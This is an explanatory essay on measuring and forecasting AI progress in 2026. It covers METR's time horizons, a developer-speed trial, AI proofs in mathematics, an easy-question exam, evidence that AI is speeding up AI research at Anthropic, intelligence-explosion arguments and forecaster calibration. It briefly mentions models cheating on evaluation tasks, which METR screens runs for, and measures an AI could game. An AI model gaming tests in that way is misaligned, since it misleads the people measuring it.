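Tests that give no credit for partly correct answers can make gradual improvement look sudden. If a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, and its errors are independent, raising its accuracy on each digit from 50% to 70% barely changes its score, while raising it from 80% to 99% lifts the score from 11% to 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, an apparent jump in ability became a smooth curve. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two marking rules, one of which gave no credit for partly correct answers. Such abilities are called emergent because they seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Wei and colleagues had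 warned that strict marking could hide gradual gains, though they didn't think it explained every case.

A jump in the strict score, which counts only fully correct answers, still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done, such as an employer. A tax return with one wrong step in ten is no use to the person filing it. For forecasting, however, a strict score near zero is weak evidence that an ability is far away, and a steep rise is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Accuracy on each step would be a better guide, but nobody knows how to divide most jobs into steps and measure it.

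### METR's time horizons

Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum. But to calculate one, METR has to know how long each task takes a person. It usually has about four people attempt a task, discards the failed attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that METR lacked valid measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating before it fits the curve that gives the horizon.

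Discarding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If four engineers try a task and only the quickest finishes, the data include only that engineer's time. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the resulting horizons were 28% to 47% longer.

METR (2026) estimated in its January update that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For recent models the doubling time has been about half that. After METR's November update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Those two figures are consistent if a working week is 40 hours, which would make Astra's horizon about 22 times the 110 minutes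 of o3, released 17 months earlier. That is four and a half doublings, or one every 3.8 months, although METR changed its tasks in between.

Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that AI abilities "are getting harder to measure". To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has few. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the old suite. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a Twitter post quoted by Understanding AI.

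The longest tasks have the least reliable human completion times. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January suite that take a person more than eight hours, only five had measured times. Errors in the task lengths tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR very roughly estimates that correcting these errors would cut those horizons by 30%, but it couldn't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. Better measurements would be expensive. To time four people on a month-long task, METR would have to pay for four months of skilled work, and some of the four people would probably fail.

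The growth rate is much better established than the horizon of any one model. Suppose METR has misjudged every task length by the same factor c. Each horizon h is then wrong by that factor too, but

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

so every point on the chart moves up or down by the same distance and the slope stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without more data from METR.

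A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, estimates how difficult each task is for AI and finds that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the growth after it was less impressive than it looks on the chart. This doesn't weaken the later gains, because beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks are harder for AI.

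### When AI slowed programmers down

METR has also tested whether AI helps people with their own work. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed it had cut the time by about 20%.

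At the time, the best models had horizons of around an hour, so the result surprised many people. Part of the explanation is that METR's tasks suit a newcomer with clear instructions, while these developers knew their code intimately and had high standards for it. A simple calculation shows how much the standard matters. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes, and it takes 20 minutes to instruct an AI and check its attempt. If the attempt is good enough with probability s, and the developer otherwise starts again, the average time is

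$$20 + 60\,(1 - s) \text{ minutes}$$

If half of the AI's attempts succeed, a task takes 50 minutes on average and AI saves time. If only a fifth succeed, the average is 68 minutes, and AI slows the developer down by 13%. The same model could produce both results if half its attempts passed the automatic tests but only a fifth passed the developer's own review.

The slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. METR called it a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and had begun a longer replication by the time of its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). In the early results METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial seemed to be about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though the margin of error for each group included a small slowdown. METR didn't trust these figures, because many developers had refused to submit tasks they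 didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true speedup may have been larger.

The developers' mistake about their own speed is a more lasting reason for caution. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They may have been right, since models had improved greatly. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or greater gains. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

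METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that didn't require anyone to give up AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour result, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that better models help people more, but the pilot only compares two models with each other, and a script's running time is among the easiest results to score.

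### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has produced the most impressive results, and neither leaked questions nor lenient marking can account for them. In 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve and whose answers a computer can check. The leading models then solved fewer than 2% of them. The best score was about 40% at the start of 2026, and Todd reports that it reached 94% by September. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and had access to most of the questions and solutions, so it was reasonable to ask whether its models' scores were inflated.

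Proofs of open problems avoid that doubt, because there was no known answer to leak. In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, and in August OpenAI released ten proofs in mathematics and computer science. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but told Zvi Mowshowitz's readers in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

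AI can now prove things that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. This challenges the view that language models can only recombine answers from their training data. But mathematics is also the field where developers can most easily tell a model whether it has succeeded. A proof checker applies the same standard to every proof, however confidently it is written, and few other professions have a comparable tool.

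Mathematics also involves more than proof, as Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* in August, three months before the Riemann proof. Machines took over numerical calculation in the 20th century and much of the manipulation of formulas since then, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord thinks the same may happen with proof. He ranks the ability to ask good questions above proof, and the ability to open new fields highest of all.

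Ord argues that somebody has to pick out the interesting statements to prove, because there are too many statements to go through them all. Those that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones that way. Coming up with new fields is harder still. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, with drawings in the sand. Mathematicians took another two thousand years to think of them, so a lack of technical power can't have been what held them back.

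Ord also tries to measure how much of the work behind a theorem goes into posing the question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the resulting theorem except one bit, the answer. This is true, but information is a poor measure of effort. By that measure, Riemann did nearly all the work on his hypothesis when he stated it in one line in 1859, since a proof would add only one bit.

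The Riemann proof doesn't refute Ord, since Riemann asked the question. Some of the year's other results come closer to refuting him. One is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof uses a completely new construction. That sounds like an example of finding powerful new methods, which Ord counts as another important kind of mathematical work, separate from proof. He says there is very little evidence on whether AI can ask good questions, because nobody has a good benchmark for it, and for the same reason developers have no good reward for training it. He thinks AI may take over this work too, perhaps very quickly.

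How much this gap matters depends on what counts as human-level. Hardly anyone founds a field of mathematics, so an AI that couldn't do so could still match people at nearly all cognitive work, but it would fall short of the best human experts. Much ordinary work also involves choosing the right question, such as deciding which of a patient's symptoms to investigate or which of a company's problems to fix first.

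### Humanity's First Exam

Four days after the Riemann proof, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. The same generation of models makes mistakes on it that look absurd. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants.

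The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models. They calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered every question in a family four times. The last column shows what the second figure would be if every try were equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | All 16, if errors were independent |
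|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try and averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. That average is much higher than it would be if errors were independent, because each model's mistakes cluster on particular questions, some of which it never gets right. A business can work around clustered errors more easily than random ones if it can find them, but a company that tests a model on one version of a task could easily miss the version it fails. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four versions, it usually had trouble with just one and got the other three right every time. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same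 version.

These results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. Nobody asked the people to answer 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. Four people answered the original question in each family, with pen and paper, and they were right 90.8% of the time. The best models beat that on a single try, even though the choice of questions favored the people. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed and at least three of the four people had solved.

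The exam does show that models and people find different things hard. People did best on questions about images and worst on math and logic, while models did the opposite. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Longer reasoning barely helped with these. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on all 16 tries fell by 42 points on math questions but only three on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key detail the researchers had changed. Marcus has predicted this kind of error since 1998, although it is now rare.

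An AI that proves theorems but sometimes misreads charts needs supervision on work that involves charts. But the exam doesn't show that the problem will last. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on all 16 tries for 50% of the families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was right on all 16 for 74%.

### Which abilities the scores cover

METR found similar exponential trends outside software, in areas such as math contests, scientific questions and computer use, but the time horizons differed greatly between areas. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, a claim METR doesn't make.

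Such large gaps may close sooner than their size suggests. Suppose AI has a 40-hour horizon in software and a horizon one hundredth as long, 24 minutes, in some other kind of work. Reaching 40 hours there would take 6.6 doublings, which is two years at 3.6 months per doubling, or nearly four at the old pace of seven months. Closing a thousandfold gap would take three years at the faster pace or almost six at the slower one. So a person who expects the same growth everywhere can accept that AI is very uneven and still expect human-level AI soon. Equal growth is the weakest assumption in this argument, because developers have no easy way to grade many of the tasks on which AI is furthest behind.

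METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them than on coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the view that models' judgment lags behind their coding ability. But "useful" is an all-or-nothing mark, so a score of zero doesn't show whether the designs were hopeless or nearly good enough. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

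Test scores now cover much of what people do at work. They are strong evidence that AI can answer most simple questions about text and solve well-defined problems in math, science and software, including some that take a skilled newcomer days. They are weaker evidence that AI can see accurately, do a task correctly every time, or produce work that an expert colleague would accept without changes, because tests of these abilities are newer and show larger gaps.

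Other abilities hardly appear in the scores. No widely used benchmark measures whether an AI learns from its mistakes over six months in one job, whether its colleagues come to trust it, or whether it picks the right problem when the result will take years to arrive. Rising scores alone can't show whether these abilities will improve along with the measured ones, so forecasters have to assume that they will if they expect human-level AI soon, or that they won't if they expect a long wait.

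## Whether AI that does AI research will speed up progress

Many people who expect AI's weaker abilities to catch up within a few years now say this will happen because AI has begun to do the research that improves AI. If that research speeds up enough, years of progress could happen in months, and even a large gap would close quickly. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Whether one would follow depends on how fast the research gets harder.

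### How the loop works

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest form of the loop. A company gives an AI model some of its research work, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Because the company can run many copies of the model at once, it finds better training methods and data sooner. Those improvements produce a model that is more capable or costs less to run, which the company then uses for the next round of research. None of this requires new chips, which take years to design and manufacture.

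Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models, a single leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Adding researchers also helps less and less, because some of them duplicate what others are doing. A small model shows which effect wins. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers. Let s be how many times as fast research goes with twice the researchers, and f how many times as much work the next doubling of efficiency takes. Then

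$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{f}{s}$$

Progress accelerates if s is larger than f and fades if s is smaller. The table uses s = 2 and a first doubling time of 4.6 months, which is the pace if methods improve sixfold a year.

| Doubling | Each takes 1.52 times the work of the last | Each takes 2.6 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.6 months | 4.6 months |
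| Second | 3.5 months | 6.0 months |
| Third | 2.7 months | 7.8 months |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 10.2 months |
| Eighth | 0.7 months | 29 months |
| All eight (256-fold) | 17 months | 9 years |

At a constant pace, eight doublings would take about three years. So a company in the last column would progress more slowly than before, even after automating all its research, unless it also bought more chips.

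Economists usually express the same condition as a single number, r, equal to log s divided by log f. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, based on past progress in three areas of AI research, that put r between 1.2 and 1.9. The accelerating column has an r of about 1.7. Chan and colleagues calculate that at such levels the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the estimates rest on limited data and describe a company that has already automated all its research.

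### How strong the loop is today

No company has fully automated AI research yet, so the strength of the feedback loop now depends on how much AI helps researchers who still do part of the work. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how much help would be needed for AI progress to keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and chips. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimated that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

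One doubling of METR's time horizon corresponds to about five index points, so at 15% a point, each doubling of the time horizon would also double research productivity. At 9%, each doubling raises productivity by about half. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, but not by a huge margin, and Cunningham and colleagues thought it was getting stronger. Two of them called the calculation "very loose" in a note that METR (2026) published on an earlier version of the paper. They saw several possible bottlenecks but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

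### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

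METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. Other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

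The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analyzed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration is an illusion, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

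Whether progress seems to be speeding up also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, when the company announced a model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included, but outsiders can't test them.

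Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions don't suggest that METR was hiding doubts. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. This matters most for the 80% figure, because the public can see a trend in the scores but not METR's reasons for attributing that trend to AI.

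Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a document published in August, it said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. A factor of two is part of a warning threshold in the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

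### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling research

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more. Cotra (2026) gives two reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Second, researchers need chips for experiments as well as their own labor. If labor and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times the labor. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

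The next table applies her reasoning to the growth rates used earlier, fourfold a year for compute and sixfold for methods.

| Overall progress | Better methods | Researchers' labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
| 1.7 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 21 |

Cotra settles on a labor speedup of very roughly ten times. Her figure is higher than the table's because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. A tenfold speedup would be as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for every day that passed outside.

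Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This agreement is only weak evidence, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed, and better models don't necessarily make people better at judging it. The labor figure is also very sensitive to METR's estimate. If Anthropic's true acceleration is 1.4, its researchers are about three times as fast, which is still impressive but much less than ten times.

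### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

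They start from an acceleration of 1.7 due to AI alone. METR's figures give about that if AI caused 80% of the increase above the old pace:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

The same calculation gives 1.3 with METR's all-developer figure, and from 1.1 to 2.5 across its other analyses. The 1.9 and the 80% are also not quite comparable, because the 1.9 is an average over the past year while the 80% refers to the current acceleration.

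Lifland and colleagues then compare several ways of getting from the current pace to a date.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
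| Extend the growth in how much each index point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a self-sustaining explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Project's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the dates fall within about a year of one another, but the methods are not independent because they rely heavily on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. An error in either source would move several dates together. The earliest date comes from a model in which this much acceleration had less than a 4% chance, even in the fastest version, so that date depends on a small set of unusual runs. When the forecasters also required the runs to match an estimate of 1.2 for May, the dates moved later.

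The automation method's forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the share keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds multiplying at the same rate as before, it will pass 90% in early 2027. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the 26% estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

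Doing a high share of the work wouldn't be enough by itself, either. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people still had to do the rest, research would go at most ten times as fast, and the company would still badly need those people. A superhuman AI researcher has to be good enough at the last 10% that the company would choose it over the best human team.

However, several of the simpler methods are biased toward underestimating progress. They assume that the recent trend will continue, but a company that automates more of its research should progress faster than that.

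### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expects superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away.

Patel starts from how quickly AI went from failing at school arithmetic to solving famous open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. It solved them by working persistently and connecting ideas from distant fields. Patel accepts Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking good questions itself, but he thinks this matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that works. A machine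 that tried thousands of plausible ideas and kept the few that lowered the loss would be very useful to the company.

Patel uses the transformer as an example. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers knew that attention, its central mechanism, could help a model pass information across long texts. A researcher he knows argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, AI that is good at combining known ideas might find many such improvements before it needs a deep new theory.

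The argument depends on how easily a company can check a new idea. AI research is easier to check than most work but harder to check than mathematics. A computer can check a proof from start to finish, but a new training method may look good in a small model and fail in a large one. Patel and Jerry Han acknowledged in their own study that many advances in model design matter most at large sizes.

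Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) takes up a related objection from Cindy Wu, that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures an AI can't cheat on. Patel suggests measuring the loss on unseen text, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system trained only on pre-1700 writing could work out general relativity. Wu also thinks he gives too little attention to data. Patel answers that past gains in pretraining data came mainly from better filtering and better AI-written text, work that machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

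Those tests would be hard to pass by memorizing answers, but a company could still make progress on all of them without learning how to train a reliable accountant. The reply about data is also stronger for pretraining than for later training, where a model must practice a particular kind of work and someone must judge the result.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if development does not slow. He was speaking for himself, and by superintelligence he means AI much better than people at almost everything. The estimate is bold, but it leaves a two in three chance that superintelligence will not have arrived by November 2027. If the chance stayed at one in three each year, the cumulative chance would reach about 70% after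 three years, so Christiano's figure fits Patel's date of 2030 better than it fits a confident forecast of 2027.

Christiano's judgment deserves weight because he has led safety work at OpenAI and in the US government. But he, Patel and the AI Futures Project all reached their conclusions in the weeks around METR's assessment, so their agreement is not three independent pieces of evidence.

### Naam's objections

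Ramez Naam, a technology writer who foresaw how cheap solar power would become, made the fullest skeptical case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), which came out on September 27, about five weeks before METR published. He agrees that AI is helping to improve AI and expects incredibly fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but he doubts that progress will keep accelerating on its own. He argues that, on the best current data, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

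He thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that the final result improves much less than impressive figures about AI's work would imply. At Anthropic, for example, AI was writing more than 80% of approved code by May 2026, but METR's highest estimate is that overall progress was only about three times as fast as before.

Naam also argues that AI companies have kept up their pace of progress only by adding resources exponentially. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the total supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's staff had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stopped growing, AI would have to make them 2.5 times as productive each year just to make up for the lost hiring. AI could therefore contribute a great deal to research without speeding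 up progress.

Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model but estimates a far weaker loop than they do. By their figures, the loop would need to be only 1.7 times as strong as it is now. Naam's figure of five to ten times implies that each index point now adds only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity, instead of 9%. The 9% comes from engineers' reports on their own work, and people tend to overestimate such gains, so Naam could be right that it is too high. But if the loop were as weak as he describes, it would be hard to explain how AI has already increased Anthropic's overall pace by something like 70%.

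METR's findings directly challenge another of Naam's points, that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. His reading was reasonable for someone who could see only public models. The findings don't refute it, because one doubling of the pace doesn't show that the pace will keep doubling. Naam said that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Experiments, training runs and uneven progress

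The supply of chips for experiments may be the most serious limit. Suppose AI gave a company 100 times as much research labor but no more chips. If labor and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, research would go ten times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, and the chips are already fully used, research might speed up only if AI chose better ideas to test.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to answer its title question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but its two models gave conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues say the answer depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, better software alone probably can't cause an intelligence explosion. Scaling laws suggest that some experiments can stay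 small, since researchers can already predict a large model's loss from much smaller models.

Training time is also a limit. In the accelerating example above, the third doubling takes less than three months, but a large training run can take at least that long. A company could fit several improvements into one run, or keep improving a finished model with further training, but nobody knows how much that would help. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a curve can become vertical only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks toward zero. If each trip takes three months and triples AI's ability, ability grows 81-fold in a year. That would be extraordinary, but people would still have three months between steps.

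AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of the total computing power. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Progress would speed up and then slow down. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, predicts a similar pattern, with more waste and repetition as companies add more agents to a problem.

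According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against an imminent stall, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. A temporary speedup can also look like the start of runaway acceleration until the easy gains run out.

METR examined only one company. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026, though the company may have been catching up after a failed attempt to scale. Patel reports that the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. This shows that they found the agents useful, but not how much the agents added to their research output.

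### What a faster pace does to the date

Human-level AI could come much sooner without anything like an intelligence explosion. Suppose it would take ten more years if progress continued at its pace from before October 2025.

| Pace from now on, compared with the old one | Years until human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Twice as fast for one more year, then back to normal | 9 |
| 1.4 times as fast throughout | 7 |
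| Twice as fast throughout | 5 |
| Twice as fast now, and doubling every year | 2 |

METR's evidence is compatible with all four rows. It makes a long wait less likely, but whether the wait is nine years or two depends on what happens next.

The table also assumes that all of AI's abilities speed up together. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which include much of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these narrow abilities could accelerate without the broader ones that most jobs need, for instance if developers lack data on those jobs. Patel replies that the best methods have turned out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first used reasoning models on math and simple code. Both spread to many other kinds of work, so some spillover is likely. But a better learning method still needs data, and faster AI research will not by itself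 make records of how people handle a difficult client or a six-month project plentiful.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion in 2027 very seriously but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at under 50%, "but not so far under". He objects to treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if AI companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

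## Which forecasters have been overconfident so far

A forecast of a date can have a median that is too early or too late, or a range that is too narrow. Suppose two people both have a median of 2040 for some milestone, but one has an 80% interval of 2037 to 2044 and the other has one of 2028 to 2075. If the milestone arrives in 2030, both medians were ten years too late, but only the person with the narrow interval was overconfident.

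Most records of AI forecasts compare a single number with the outcome, which tests the forecaster's central estimate but not the range around it. Testing the range requires many intervals or probabilities on many different questions. The questions need to differ because if a hundred people miss the same one after a new model surprises them all, their errors are closer to one mistake than to a hundred.

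### Ranges that could not all be right

Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each as a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. Carlini (2025) published the responses the following February, before anyone could grade them, but they already showed overconfidence. For one question, respondents forecast what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Whatever the answer turns out to be, at most half of their ranges will contain it, when about 90% should.

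That result alone wouldn't prove much, because many careful people can be wrong about the same surprising outcome. But Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, and people whose ranges disagree that much on every question can't be well calibrated on average. The quiz therefore shows that the ranges were too narrow, but not whether they were centered too early or too late.

Carlini saw overconfidence among both enthusiasts and doubters. Some doubters were 90% sure that AI would still be in the bottom half of a programming contest in 2027, even though OpenAI's o1 was probably already in the top half. Some enthusiasts gave ranges for unemployment that included only figures well above 4%. However, the respondents were readers of one website who had nothing at stake, and some may not have thought hard about what 90% means.

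A more committed group did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. A little over a third of them also gave 80% intervals.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
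| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
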